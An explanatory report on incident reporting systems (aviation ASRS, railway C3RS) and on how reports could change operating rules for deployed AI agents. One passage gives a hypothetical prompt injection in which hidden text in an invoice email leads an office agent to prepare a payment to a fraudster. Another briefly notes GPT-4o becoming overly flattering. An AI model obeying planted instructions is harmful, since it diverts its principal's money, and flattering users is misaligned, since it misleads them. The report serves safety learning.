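# Incident reporting for deployed AI agents and how reports change operating rules

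## What an incident report is and what counts as an operating rule

An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, that someone files to help keep it from happening again. Pilots, railway staff and nurses file them. The practice is now spreading to AI agents, which are programs that can send email, edit code or make payments on someone's behalf. As in older fields, the difficulty is getting what one operator learns to the people who can change the rules for everyone. US aviation has the oldest large system for confidential reports, which it set up after a crash in 1974.

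On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to nearby Dulles because of high crosswinds. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the controller cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean that he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the figure on the side view of his approach chart. The overhead view showed 3,400 feet for the leg into Round Hill, a navigation point that the aircraft had not yet reached. He noticed that figure during the descent, discussed it with his crew and decided that it did not apply to them. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

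Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. After landing safely, they worked out from the chart that they had been at 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out. The captain reported this through an internal safety programme that United had started that January. United then reminded all its crews that after the words "cleared for approach" they were generally on their own and should check every minimum altitude before descending, but TWA's crews never saw the reminder.

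Short versions of this story, including the one in NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), are mostly right that the lesson stayed inside one company, but the NTSB's account shows that others also knew of the problem. United contacted the control tower at Dulles, which belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that also runs air traffic control. United then decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA as a whole. The US Air Force and TWA itself had separately told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no potential misunderstanding, but the NTSB did not accept this. The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe flight procedures around airports, and witnesses said that people kept quiet because they feared punishment.

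The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* lists the main rule changes after the crash: controllers had to give altitude restrictions on approaches of this kind, the regulations on what pilots do after being cleared for one were revised, and airliners had to carry a device that warns of rising ground. The FAA also set up an incident reporting system, which NASA has run since April 1976.

### Incidents, near misses and who knows the reporter's name

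An incident is an event in which a person or a system caused harm or broke a limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because a safeguard held. United's October flight was both, because the crew went below a minimum altitude but nobody got hurt.

Official definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Under the eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions* (the eCFR is the online text of US federal regulations), an aircraft accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage. An incident is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that "affects or could affect the safety of operations", so a near miss counts as an incident in American aviation law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow, defines AI incidents more narrowly. In the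 OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an "AI incident" requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and an event that is only potentially harmful is an "AI hazard". An aviation scheme that collected only what the OECD calls incidents would have excluded United's October report.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions now in use and found that they differ on whether harm must have happened. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm" events. They also ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model should count as one incident or many. This matters in practice for agents because thousands of them may run on the same model and can all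 mishandle the same kind of email in the same way.

Reports also differ in how much they reveal about the person who files them. The receiver of a confidential report knows the reporter's identity and withholds it, while an anonymous report reveals it to no one. CIRAS, an independent British body that has taken safety concerns from transport workers since 1996, accepts only confidential reports. CIRAS's *Confidential vs anonymous reporting* explains that its analysts need to be able to reach the reporter to ask follow-up questions, pass on the company's reply and take the reporter's further questions back to the company.

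The drawback is that the reporter has to trust the receiver. Two protections support that trust. The first is de-identification, which means removing from a report whatever would reveal the persons or companies involved. This covers more than names, since a colleague may be able to guess from a date, a route or a job title. CIRAS analysts go through the details with the reporter for this reason, and destroy any identifying details they hold once they close the report. The second is a safe harbour, a promise in law or policy that reporting in good faith will not bring certain penalties. United's programme had both. Crew members could leave their names out, and the company promised that it would not punish anyone based on a report or volunteer identities to outsiders.

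### Where a report can go

The law can require a company to report incidents to a regulator, which has the major advantage of not depending on anyone's goodwill. But the requirement covers only what the law defines as reportable, and the company is reporting to a body that may penalise it. Some researchers want mandatory reporting to cover every incident and near miss. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could increase the burden on both reporters and authorities, particularly if staff have to read each report.

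In voluntary confidential reporting, the people who were there tell a neutral body what happened and why, and that body has no power to punish them. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the agency's own reporting system, explains that the FAA expected its enforcement role to discourage reporting, so it asked NASA to take the reports. Such a system can collect near misses that no law would require anyone to disclose, but it cannot show how common a problem is, because the people who choose to report are not a representative sample.

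Much of what outsiders can read about AI incidents comes from public databases compiled largely from news stories, such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database, which also takes submissions from the public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that these collections lack most of what an investigator would want: logs of the agent's actions, details of the system and information about its tools. They are good for following broad trends and keeping public attention on a problem. But near misses seldom make the news, so a database of this type would have had an entry for the Dulles crash in December 1974 and probably none for the near miss that October.

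United's own programme was instead an internal company channel, which NASA calls a "closed" system. Staff may tell their employer things they would not tell a national body, and the employer can fit the remedy to its own operations. But fear of liability can distort what people say, and a company may be tempted to withhold findings that make it look bad. The rest of the industry can't learn from those findings unless the company shares them. AI companies that investigate failures of their own products are in much the same position. Ezell and colleagues note that these companies hold the full records but have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

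### What an agent is, and the layers of its rules

In this report, an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, not only by answering in text. It consists of a language model, which takes in and produces text, and scaffolding, the ordinary program code around the model. The scaffolding gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and any results from tools. When the model's output calls for a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished. The trace is the stored record of prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its instructions and permissions. One company can be both.

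For example, an office agent in the accounts department of a mid-sized firm might read the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, compare each invoice with the firm's purchase orders, and pay the ones that match.

Operating rules are the instructions, permissions and procedures that determine what an operator or agent may do and how. For the crews flying into Dulles, they included federal regulations, the approach chart, the controllers' handbook and the airline's manuals. An AI agent's rules also come in layers, which different parties control.

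| Layer | What it fixes | In the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Tendencies that the developer builds into the model through data, feedback and training methods | The model gives the firm's instructions more weight than text inside an email |
| Written instructions | The standing text that accompanies every task, known as the system prompt | "Pay only invoices that match a purchase order" |
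| Tool permissions | The tools, accounts and data that the agent can reach | One mailbox, one bank account, a daily spending cap |
| Approval and monitoring | The actions that wait for a person, and the checks that run on the rest | A clerk confirms any payment above €1,000 |
| The organisation's procedures | What the people around the agent must do | Staff phone a supplier whose bank details have changed |

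Some of these layers constrain an agent more firmly than others. Training and written instructions make some behaviour more likely, but they do not rule anything out. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a car dealership's system prompt casts its agent as a car salesman, but the agent may still research an unrelated question if a user asks. Permissions are firmer, because an agent without the credentials for an account cannot pay from it, whatever text the model produces. This holds only if the deployer has kept the permissions narrow, and Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the common contributors to incidents.

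The layers also differ in how predictable a change is. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become overly flattering. The company, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, said that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. Editing a system prompt is far quicker, but it can fail just as publicly. A month later, a change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, meant to produce a specific response on one political topic, led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

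Now suppose that the office agent opens an invoice email in which a fraudster has hidden a line of text telling it to use new bank details. This is a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, hoping that the model will follow them instead of its real ones. The agent prepares a payment of €4,800 to the fraudster's account. Because the sum is above €1,000, the agent waits for the clerk, who spots the unfamiliar account and cancels the payment, making this a near miss. If the invoice had been for €900, the agent would have done the same thing, but the money would have gone and the firm would have had an incident. The firm can get nearly all the information from the near miss that it would have got from the loss, and only has to write it down.

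The firm could respond at almost any layer, such as by requiring approval for every payment to new bank details, removing the agent's ability to change those details, or adding a line to the system prompt. Each would be a corrective action, which is a change to a rule, tool, training or equipment made because of a report. None of them would help other firms whose agents run on the same model. The model's developer might help those firms by making the model more resistant to hidden instructions, but it would first have to hear about the case.

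### From an event to a changed rule

First, someone has to notice the event. For agents, software can do much of this by filtering inputs and outputs and checking logs afterward, but it does not catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also found no widely adopted system for catching AI near misses, although catching near misses is a normal part of detection in older high-risk industries.

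An incident report has to contain enough for someone who was not there to work out the cause. In the invoice case, a developer could do little with a note that "the agent nearly paid a fraudster" unless it came with the email, the trace and the model version.

The receiver then assigns a severity grade, which determines how fast the report is handled and by whom. United made an informal judgement of this kind in October 1974. It asked several of its pilots to review the approach chart. All of them read it correctly, so the company concluded that a reminder would be enough. In hindsight this was the wrong test, because two crews misread the chart in flight even though it could be read correctly.

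A single report may look like one person's mistake, so somebody also has to look for a pattern across many reports. Before the crash, the evidence of a pattern was split among different offices. The FAA had the complaints from the Air Force and TWA, while United and the Dulles tower knew about the near miss. Once someone has found a pattern, someone with authority over the rule has to change it.

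Software may be able to take over part of this sequence for agents. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an incident while an agent is running, contains the damage and restores a safe state where it can, and then writes a new guardrail rule to prevent a repeat. The paper tests the system on agents that write code, operate a computer or act in a physical setting. It scores detection, recovery and prevention separately, with people judging the results, and describes the response as robust for the coding agents. Such a system could turn incidents into new rules much faster within one deployment, but, like United's reminder, a rule written this way protects other organisations only if someone passes it on.

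The last step is to check that the change is in effect and works as intended. After contacting the Dulles tower, United's representative believed that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 nautical miles from the airport and would follow the flight on radar when their other duties allowed. Six weeks later the controller cleared Flight 514 at 44 miles. Checking a few arrivals in November would have shown whether anything at Dulles had changed.

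## How a pilot's report becomes a changed procedure

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA funds it. The system exists so that a near miss like United's in October 1974 becomes known outside the airline where it happened. NASA has no power to fix the problems people report and can only alert those who do. Whether a report leads to a change therefore depends largely on how well NASA's analysts pick out the important reports and on what the recipients then do.

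Suppose a controller tells a captain to hold at a radio beacon, which means flying a racetrack-shaped pattern until there is room ahead. She flies the pattern shown on her chart, and the controller asks why she is on the wrong side of the beacon. They discover that their charts differ. Nobody gets hurt, and that evening she fills in an ASRS form.

### From the form to the public database

The form has a strip at the top for her name and address. Below it are fields for the type of flight, the aircraft, the weather and the airspace, and space for her own account of what happened. Connell, in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, considers this account the most valuable part because the people involved can explain how they noticed a problem and how they got out of it.

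NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data up to December 2023, describes how staff handle a report. They stamp it with the date of receipt, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are mostly former pilots, controllers and mechanics, and *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021) gives ten years in the field as the minimum. They classify the event and decide how urgently others need to know about it. If the report describes a hazard that could affect another crew, such as a wrong chart, they can send out a warning at this point, long before the report reaches the database.

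A few reports leave the confidential system at this stage. According to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while he was director of ASRS, a lawyer with a background in aviation read the incoming reports. Accounts of crimes went to the Department of Justice and accounts of aircraft accidents to the NTSB, both with the reporter's name attached, and NASA told the reporter. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 12 accident reports among the 1,464 that arrived in the first three months. They asked NASA's lawyers about one possible crime, and the lawyers decided it was not a crime.

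If the controller also filed a report, the analysts combine the two into one record with both accounts of the event. They classify every report broadly but code only selected ones in detail. One event can carry several codes. For example, if an equipment failure causes a crew to depart from its clearance and come too close to another aircraft, the analyst records all three. Someone can then find every case in which a particular failure had a particular result.

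An analyst who finds something unclear can telephone the captain, perhaps to ask which edition of the chart she was using. Staff made over 150 such follow-up contacts in the first three months. This was possible because about 99% of reporters had identified themselves. Reynard thought the calls also built trust, and that both the analyst and the reporter learned from going over the event again.

The analyst then de-identifies the report, replacing personal and company names and any aircraft names or numbers with substitutes. According to Hooey, the analyst does this case by case, and it takes operational experience to protect the people involved without losing what matters for safety. One of the first alerts shows how much detail can be lost. A pilot flying home at night with his family could not switch on the runway lights by radio. He did not want to divert to a field 50 miles away and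 then have to find transport home, so he looked for the runway with his landing lights and narrowly escaped a serious accident. In the alert, NASA wrote only that the lighting system at an Illinois airport was unreliable. This was enough for someone to test the lights, but it left out why a pilot would take such a risk.

NASA sends the strip from the top of the form back to the captain and deletes its copy of the information on it. The date stamp on the strip proves she reported in time, which may protect her from a penalty if she broke a rule. In Reynard's day, the envelope also held two blank forms, a thank-you letter, the latest newsletter and sometimes a personal note from the analyst. Reynard believed that people who volunteer information to the government and hear nothing back will stop doing it.

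After a final check of the coding, the record goes into a database that anyone can search online. NASA destroys the paper and electronic copies of the original report. This protects the captain's identity, but it also means NASA can't ask the captain any more questions.

The FAA sometimes needed to know whether a pilot it was investigating had filed a report. In 1976 NASA kept a separate file for this purpose, which listed the date, time, place and type of each event without names, and it destroyed each entry 46 days after the event. The FAA consulted the file 169 times in the first three months and found a matching report in 16 cases. Billings and colleagues concluded that the scheme had at most a small effect on enforcement.

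Connell wrote that after 23 years and more than 470,000 reports, nobody had breached a reporter's confidentiality. This is NASA's own account, although a pilot whose name had leaked would have had good reason to complain in public.

### Why the operator cannot order a correction

The FAA tried to run the scheme itself before turning to NASA. It started a reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to discipline people for most of what they reported, but Reynard recalled that pilots and others soon had misgivings about the FAA's role. That August the FAA signed an agreement with NASA in which it agreed not to ask for anything that might identify a reporter, and NASA agreed not to supply it.

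This explains why NASA is separate from the enforcer, but not why it has no say over remedies. A reporting body could in principle order an airport to repaint a sign without punishing anyone. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, argued against this in a passage NASA later quoted. He thought the organisations that have to live with a change should judge its cost, benefit and feasibility, and that the reporting system would lose credibility if it took sides.

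Connell adds in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS "does not monitor or demand corrective action", because even a subtle appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. For example, if NASA campaigned for a change that pilots wanted and controllers opposed, some controllers would probably stop reporting their side of events.

The argument against NASA's involvement seems to apply much more strongly to demanding action than to monitoring it. NASA could publish a list of what each recipient promised to do, and whether they did it, without taking a view on what the remedy should be. It published a count of the replies to its alerts in its first quarterly report, without obvious damage to its reputation. Currently, the FAA, the airport or the chart publisher is responsible for checking that its own correction works.

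The separation from the FAA is also incomplete, because the FAA pays for the data collection and analysis. A committee from across the aviation industry reviews proposed changes to the programme, which somewhat limits the FAA's influence.

### What NASA sends out

The fastest output is the alert message, which is either an alert bulletin, for a serious, well-documented and urgent problem, or a "For Your Information" (FYI) notice, for a less severe one. A team of analysts decides how severe the problem is. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that reviewers flag any issue in one of seven categories that call for immediate action. The message goes to whoever could fix the problem, such as an FAA office or an airport. NASA also discusses selected alerts with the FAA and others in a monthly teleconference. Hooey put the number discussed at about 36 a year, out of 120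 to 160 alerts.

| Output | What it contains | Main recipients | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert bulletins and FYI notices | De-identified description of a hazard | The organisation able to correct it | 7,436 |
| Teleconferences | Discussion of selected alerts | FAA, NTSB and others | About 36 items a year |
| Quick responses | Analysis of the reports on one subject, usually within two to ten working days | FAA, NTSB, Congress and other government bodies | 145 |
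| Focused studies | Longer research on one subject | FAA, industry and researchers | 64 |
| *CALLBACK* newsletter | Extracts from reports, with lessons | Pilots, controllers and other subscribers | 527 monthly issues |

Except for the teleconference figure, the volumes are NASA's totals from April 1976 to December 2023. NASA issued roughly one alert for every 280 reports it received, so nearly all reports have their effect, if any, through the slower outputs or database searches.

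A government agency might ask for a quick response when it must decide something soon. Subjects have included drones and similar call signs on airline flights. A focused study can run much longer. NASA began one with the FAA in 2007 on wake vortices, the turbulent air an aircraft leaves behind it. Every quarter, its analysts record details such as aircraft spacing, aircraft type, runway layout and how strong the pilot thought the encounter was.

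*CALLBACK*, a newsletter, can do some good before anyone approves a change, because a pilot who reads about someone else's mistake can fly differently the next day. United's 1974 reminder worked similarly, but *CALLBACK* goes to the whole industry.

NASA issued 1,556 alerts between 2014 and 2023, according to its breakdown by subject. A quarter concerned the condition and maintenance of airports, 19% aircraft systems, and only 8% air traffic control procedures. So NASA was usually telling someone about faulty equipment, an obstacle or a confusing sign rather than asking for a different rule.

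### What the recipients did about the alerts

The best figures on results come from the first three months. Billings and colleagues reported that NASA sent 130 alert bulletins and had received 108 replies by August 15, 1976. They judged that 70 of the replies (65%) showed someone was acting on the problem.

The count of 70 overstates the bulletins' influence, because in 19 of those cases the recipient was already dealing with the problem when the bulletin arrived. In the other 51, the recipient had finished the work in 20 cases and had started or promised it in 31. So by that date, at most 39% of the 130 bulletins had led to a correction that was not already under way. That still seems a good result for a new system with no authority over anyone. In 15 cases the recipient investigated and found nothing that needed fixing, and in 12 the information in the bulletin was insufficient, incomplete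 or apparently wrong. NASA's recent briefing includes examples of successful alerts but no comparable breakdown, so it is hard to tell whether the rate has changed since.

Some of the early corrections were simple. A radio beacon in Ohio was transmitting the letters DEO in Morse code, although the charts listed GEO, and the operator corrected it on May 27, 1976. In Texas, a controller told a pilot to descend to 5,000 feet "when Abels", meaning after the navigation point Abels. The pilot heard "when able" and started down immediately. The FAA began the paperwork to rename the point.

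An alert about Las Vegas led to a rule change. On a moonless night, a controller cleared a pilot flying under visual rules to descend to 3,500 feet, then gave him a new heading during the descent. The pilot saw warning lights on obstacles ahead and had to ask three times for the minimum safe altitude, which was 4,800 feet. After landing, he learned that pilots flying visually are responsible for staying clear of the ground even when a controller is giving them headings. NASA already had a similar report about Las Vegas. The FAA's regional office told the tower to stop assigning visual traffic altitudes below the legal minimum, and the FAA then considered changing its procedures nationally. The hazard was much like the one that killed everyone on Flight 514, but the local rule changed after two reports rather than a crash.

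An alert's role in a change is not always so clear. Another early alert described confusion about whether an altitude restriction still applied after a second controller had amended the clearance. The FAA responded by citing a notice it had sent on March 23, 1976, three weeks before ASRS opened, which told controllers to restate such restrictions or say they were cancelled. A second notice followed, and airlines passed the information on to their crews, so the alert may have contributed to work that had already begun.

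Confidentiality can make an incident harder to investigate, as happened in Spokane, Washington. A pilot had to take evasive action to avoid another aircraft while both were in contact with the same approach controller. The FAA replied that it could not trace the event without more detail, and suggested encouraging pilots to include dates, times and altitudes in their reports. But NASA usually left dates and times out of its bulletins to protect the pilots and controllers involved. It added that it had meant to draw attention to a possible misunderstanding between pilots and controllers, not to one event.

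An alert with so little detail works well for a fault that is still there when someone goes to look, such as a beacon with the wrong letters, but much less well when the recipient has to reconstruct a past event. Limits of this kind were still a concern twenty years later, when Corrie (1997), in *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reported that an evaluation by the FAA and NASA had found a need to improve the alert process. He described the limits that come with immunity and confidentiality as the overriding factors in making progress.

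### Five recent replies

The captain with the wrong chart is invented, but in 2023 NASA issued a notice about the same kind of mismatch (FYI 2023-112). It concerned the holding pattern at the Gipper beacon (GIJ). An FAA office confirmed that the high-altitude chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern. It said it was informing the Chicago control centre and that the charts should be correct by October 5, 2023. This is about as straightforward as an alert can be, because the two charts could not both be right and one office could have them changed.

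The notice about taxiway markings at Los Angeles (FYI 2023-8) involved more judgement. An airport representative said the area met the standards but accepted that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather. The airport planned to repaint the X on the pavement, making it larger and moving it closer to the runway edge, so that nobody would think the area was in use. The markings had caused confusion despite meeting the standards, and to its credit the airport decided to improve them anyway. But the correction applied only to Los Angeles. The representative mentioned no change to the standard, so another airport with a similar layout could keep a smaller X farther from the runway edge.

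An FAA regional office replied to NASA's notice about an event at Charlotte, North Carolina (FYI 2023-166), with the airport's finding that a ramp controller, who directs aircraft near the gates, had sent a crew to the wrong spot. The airport already knew about the event and was working with its ramp controllers to make sure they gave correct instructions. NASA had titled the notice "CLT Ramp Procedures", which suggests that its analysts thought the procedures themselves might be at fault, but the airport attributed the problem to one person's miscommunication.

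The airport may well have been right, and a new rule for every slip would soon give staff more rules than they could remember. But if the layout or the wording makes the mistake easy, the next controller can make it too. United's 1974 reminder had the same weakness.

NASA presents all three cases as successes, although each reply described work that was still planned or in progress. Hooey describes a case where the recipient had finished the work and tested the result. Pilots had complained that the lights set into a runway were bright enough to spoil their night vision just before touchdown. The airport tried several settings with air traffic control, asked pilots for comments after landing, and then lowered the default brightness to the level they preferred. This is the most convincing of these corrections because the people who had complained about the problem helped check the solution.

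In another of Hooey's examples, a pilot reported that the wings had oscillated after light turbulence at 40,000 feet. The aircraft had winglets (upturned wing tips) added after it left the factory. NASA did not have to prove that there was a pattern before passing the report to the FAA. The FAA found some 40 similar incidents, linked them to the winglets, and passed the matter to the part of the agency that certifies aircraft, which started a formal review of possible remedies.

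### The slow route to a general rule

A rule that applies to every airline usually needs more than one report behind it. According to NASA's *Program Outputs*, ASRS supports the FAA and the NTSB during rule-makings by gathering and summarizing the relevant reports from its database. Reports that nobody thought worth an alert can matter here. Reynard wrote that his staff had stopped trying to define a trivial report, because several reports that looked trivial alone could point to a real problem when read together.

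NASA credits ASRS with a part in some of the best-known changes in airline flying. One is the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bans crews from nonessential activities during critical phases of flight such as take-off and landing. NASA wrote in its anniversary newsletter that the rule had "considerable ASRS input". Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest 1994* confirms the rule's date and purpose but does not credit ASRS.

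NASA's claim is plausible because crews are likely to admit in confidence that they were distracted, while investigators may struggle to establish this after a crash. Reynard found that people described human errors, often their own, in more than 70% of reports. However, the newsletter does not identify which reports or studies the FAA used, or explain how the rule would have differed without them. The FAA also had accident investigations to learn from.

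The other example is a change in the name of a pilot's role. On an airliner, one pilot controls the aircraft while the other watches the flight path and handles other tasks. The second role used to be called "pilot not flying", which makes it sound as though that pilot has nothing to do. Crews now use "pilot monitoring", and NASA traces the change back to ASRS. ASRS had published research on how well crews monitor their flights, including a study it lists among its work from 1990 to 2000. This shows that ASRS was studying the relevant problem, but not that its work led to the new name. NASA appears to be the only source for that claim.

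The same goes for two broader claims in the newsletter. NASA says ASRS was key, around 1979, to the evolution of crew resource management, which is training in how crews communicate and share decisions. It also traces the system that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft back to ASRS. Many others contributed to these developments, and NASA does not try to separate its own share from theirs. The individual alerts involve smaller changes, but they are better evidence that reports change things, because in many cases the organisation that made the correction was responding to the alert.

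Reports can also reveal when a general rule is not working. In July 1994, the Flight Safety Foundation published a review of anonymous reports, which suggested that crews were still breaking the sterile cockpit rule thirteen years after it was introduced.

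## Whether confidential reporting makes operations safer

A corrected holding pattern on an FAA chart shows that somebody acted on a report. It is harder to show that flying became safer, because nobody can count the accidents the correction prevented. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a single airline could wait decades to see a trend.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. At one American railroad, recorded incidents in one category rose from 0.3 a month to 2.8 a month in the later years of a confidential reporting scheme. Most were run-through switches, in which a train forces its way through movable rails set for a different track and damages them. But derailments there were falling, and staff said the scheme had improved the tracking of these incidents, so crews had probably just stopped hiding them. A drop in reports is also ambiguous, since the hazard may have gone or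 people may have got used to it.

A convincing test therefore needs an outcome that people can't easily hide and, ideally, a similar workplace without the scheme for comparison. The best attempt comes from the same American railways.

### How peer review teams work on the railways

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety in the US, set up its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2003. Incidents caused by human error had barely declined in a decade, and the FRA's accident database recorded what had happened but not why.

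Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, describe a railroad industry where managers relied on discipline and a 1908 injury law made matters worse. Under that law, a railroad pays an injured worker only if it was negligent, and the amount depends on each side's share of the blame, so both sides had a financial reason to accuse the other. Unions, railroads and the FRA took two years to negotiate a model agreement. The four trial sites were Union Pacific's North Platte area, Canadian Pacific's Chicago area, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, and it took until 2011 for all of them to start.

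A worker who sees or causes a close call, the railways' term for a near miss, reports it to a neutral body, at first the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and later NASA. The body's staff follow up on the report and remove identifying details, much as ASRS does, but then return the record to the railroad it came from. There, a peer review team of managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector works out the causes and recommends corrective actions. The team keeps asking why the event happened, and considers fatigue, miscommunication, production pressure and badly written regulations as well as the individual's mistake.

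Local managers can make small changes on their own authority. Anything that needs a lot of money or a new company policy goes to a group of middle and senior managers. This is a major advantage over ASRS, because the people who analyse a report work for the organisation that can change the rule, and some of them can change it themselves.

Workers also get protection from discipline. Under federal rules, a train driver who breaks certain operating rules normally loses the certificate needed to drive. The FRA waived this for events that qualified under each railroad's agreement, and agreed not to fine railroads for leaving those drivers unpunished. The protection can cover events that managers already know about. For example, a crew that runs through a switch can tell a manager immediately so that the switch gets repaired, then file a confidential report to avoid punishment. Across the three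 sites with data, the railroad would not otherwise have known about 910 of the 1,630 reported events (56%).

Many of the corrective actions were mundane. Three sites redesigned the bulletins that list speed restrictions, because crews found them hard to read. One moved a dumpster because the truck that came for it got too close to the track. The same site stopped dispatchers from changing between yard and main-line work in a single shift, and required crews to retrain if they had not worked in a yard for six months.

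### What happened to derailments

Each trial lasted five years. Ranney and colleagues compared derailments before and after C3RS and looked at injuries, disciplinary hearings, interviews and staff surveys. The railroads asked for confidentiality, so they appear in the results only by number.

| Site | Monthly reports per 100 eligible staff | Derailments counted | Change | Change at comparison site |
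|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37, later 0.87 | Caused by human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | −41% | +9% (not significant) |
| 2 | 0.75, later 0.45 | Caused by run-through switches, per month | −30% in months of high use | No comparison site |
| 3 | 0.57, later 0.80 | All yard derailments, per month | −20% (not significant) | No comparison site |
| 4 | 3.10 | All derailments, per year | −32% | −40% |

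Site 1 provides the strongest evidence. Its derailment rate fell from 4.85 to 2.87 per 100,000 cars moved, while the rate at a similar site on the same railroad hardly changed. However, Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's rate, so it had more room to improve, and some of the fall may reflect the end of an unusually bad period. Site 1 was also running another safety programme for part of the trial. The evaluators argue that the comparison shows C3RS had an effect of its own, but they had picked a comparison site without a competing programme, so the difference between the two sites could reflect either programme or both.

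The numbers are weaker at Site 2, but there is a clear account of how the scheme could have prevented derailments. Before C3RS, crews who had damaged a switch sometimes tried to fix it without telling anyone. If they got it wrong, the next train could derail. Once crews could admit the damage without punishment, managers had the switch repaired straight away. The peer review team was less sure that its own corrective actions had worked, because crews kept running through switches. So the benefit may have come mostly from the promise not to punish crews, rather than from analysis of the reports.

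The evaluators counted a month at Site 2 as "high use" if staff had reported at least one run-through switch. They compared these months with the years before C3RS and with seven later months that had no such report, and adjusted for snowfall, which can cause derailments. Injuries were also 18% lower at times of high use, but for injuries "high use" meant that the railroad was making relevant corrective actions. These definitions and comparisons are reasonable, but the evaluators could have chosen many others.

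Derailments at Site 4 fell by 32%, a statistically significant drop and a larger one than at Sites 2 or 3. But they fell by 40% in the parts of the region without C3RS, so the scheme probably had nothing to do with the drop at Site 4. Without this comparison, the scheme would have looked successful there. Nobody can rule out that the drops at Sites 2 and 3 also had causes unrelated to the scheme.

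Site 3 also held 39% fewer disciplinary hearings, which the evaluators estimated had saved $890,000. The saving is real, but it is weak evidence of improved safety because the scheme excused people from discipline whether or not they behaved more safely. For a similar reason, the evaluators refused to measure speeding by the number of drivers losing their certificates, since filing a report could itself prevent the loss. That left them without any reliable measure of speeding, the most common subject of reports.

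The study as a whole also has limitations. The Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, led the evaluation after other staff there had helped design and launch C3RS, and the FRA paid for both C3RS and the evaluation. The evaluators chose their measures partly by asking staff what improvements to expect. The sites also learned things about their own corrective actions from the evaluators' regular briefings, so a railroad without evaluators might do worse. Overall, the study makes it fairly likely that C3RS prevented some derailments at Site 1 and plausible that it did at Site 2, but 41% is probably too high an estimate for a typical railroad.

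### Why more reports did not mean more safety

Site 4 received more than twice as many reports per worker as any other site. According to Ranney and colleagues, some of its workers treated the scheme as a way to avoid punishment and gave too little detail for the peer review team to find a cause. Managers meanwhile introduced a harsher discipline system, and the scheme lost its senior sponsor. Disputes over who qualified for protection ended in discipline, and union members did not help carry out corrective actions. The share of staff willing to report fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4, while at Sites 1 and 2 it rose from about half to 83%.

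Even so, workers at all four sites came to see their supervisors as fairer. A scheme can apparently improve relations between staff and supervisors without visibly affecting accidents.

All the sites were poor at checking whether their corrective actions worked. They kept records in several places, and these did not always show who was responsible for a change or whether anyone had made it. Good results did not always keep a site in the national scheme. Both passenger railroads stayed, but the two freight railroads, Sites 1 and 4, left. Site 1 left because it did not believe that NASA's planned industry database would protect its identity. Site 4 left after failing to agree on new terms, including a proposal that every member of a crew would have to report to get protection.

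C3RS has grown since then, but it still covers only a small part of the industry. Ranney and colleagues counted eight participating railroads in 2019. By August 2022, 23 of the country's nearly 800 railroads were participating, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A large railroad has since tried C3RS, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes how that trial was set up and run. The evaluation was meant to help those involved improve the trial, not to measure its effect on accidents.

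The other later evaluation shows how hard results are to measure once a trial is over. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that most railroads tracked reports and corrective actions too informally for a quantitative assessment of each one. They relied mainly on focus groups, workshops and surveys instead. But they were able to classify 232 corrective actions that railroads had listed:

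- 43.5% were administrative or organisational, such as new procedures or training
- 27.2% were symbolic, such as signs and job aids
- 15.5% were engineering changes, such as barriers or safer equipment
- 13.8% concerned behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment.

Reports change operating rules and signs far more often than they change equipment. This makes the lack of follow-up more worrying, because a new procedure may no longer work if nobody checks on it for a year, whereas a barrier across a dangerous path still will.

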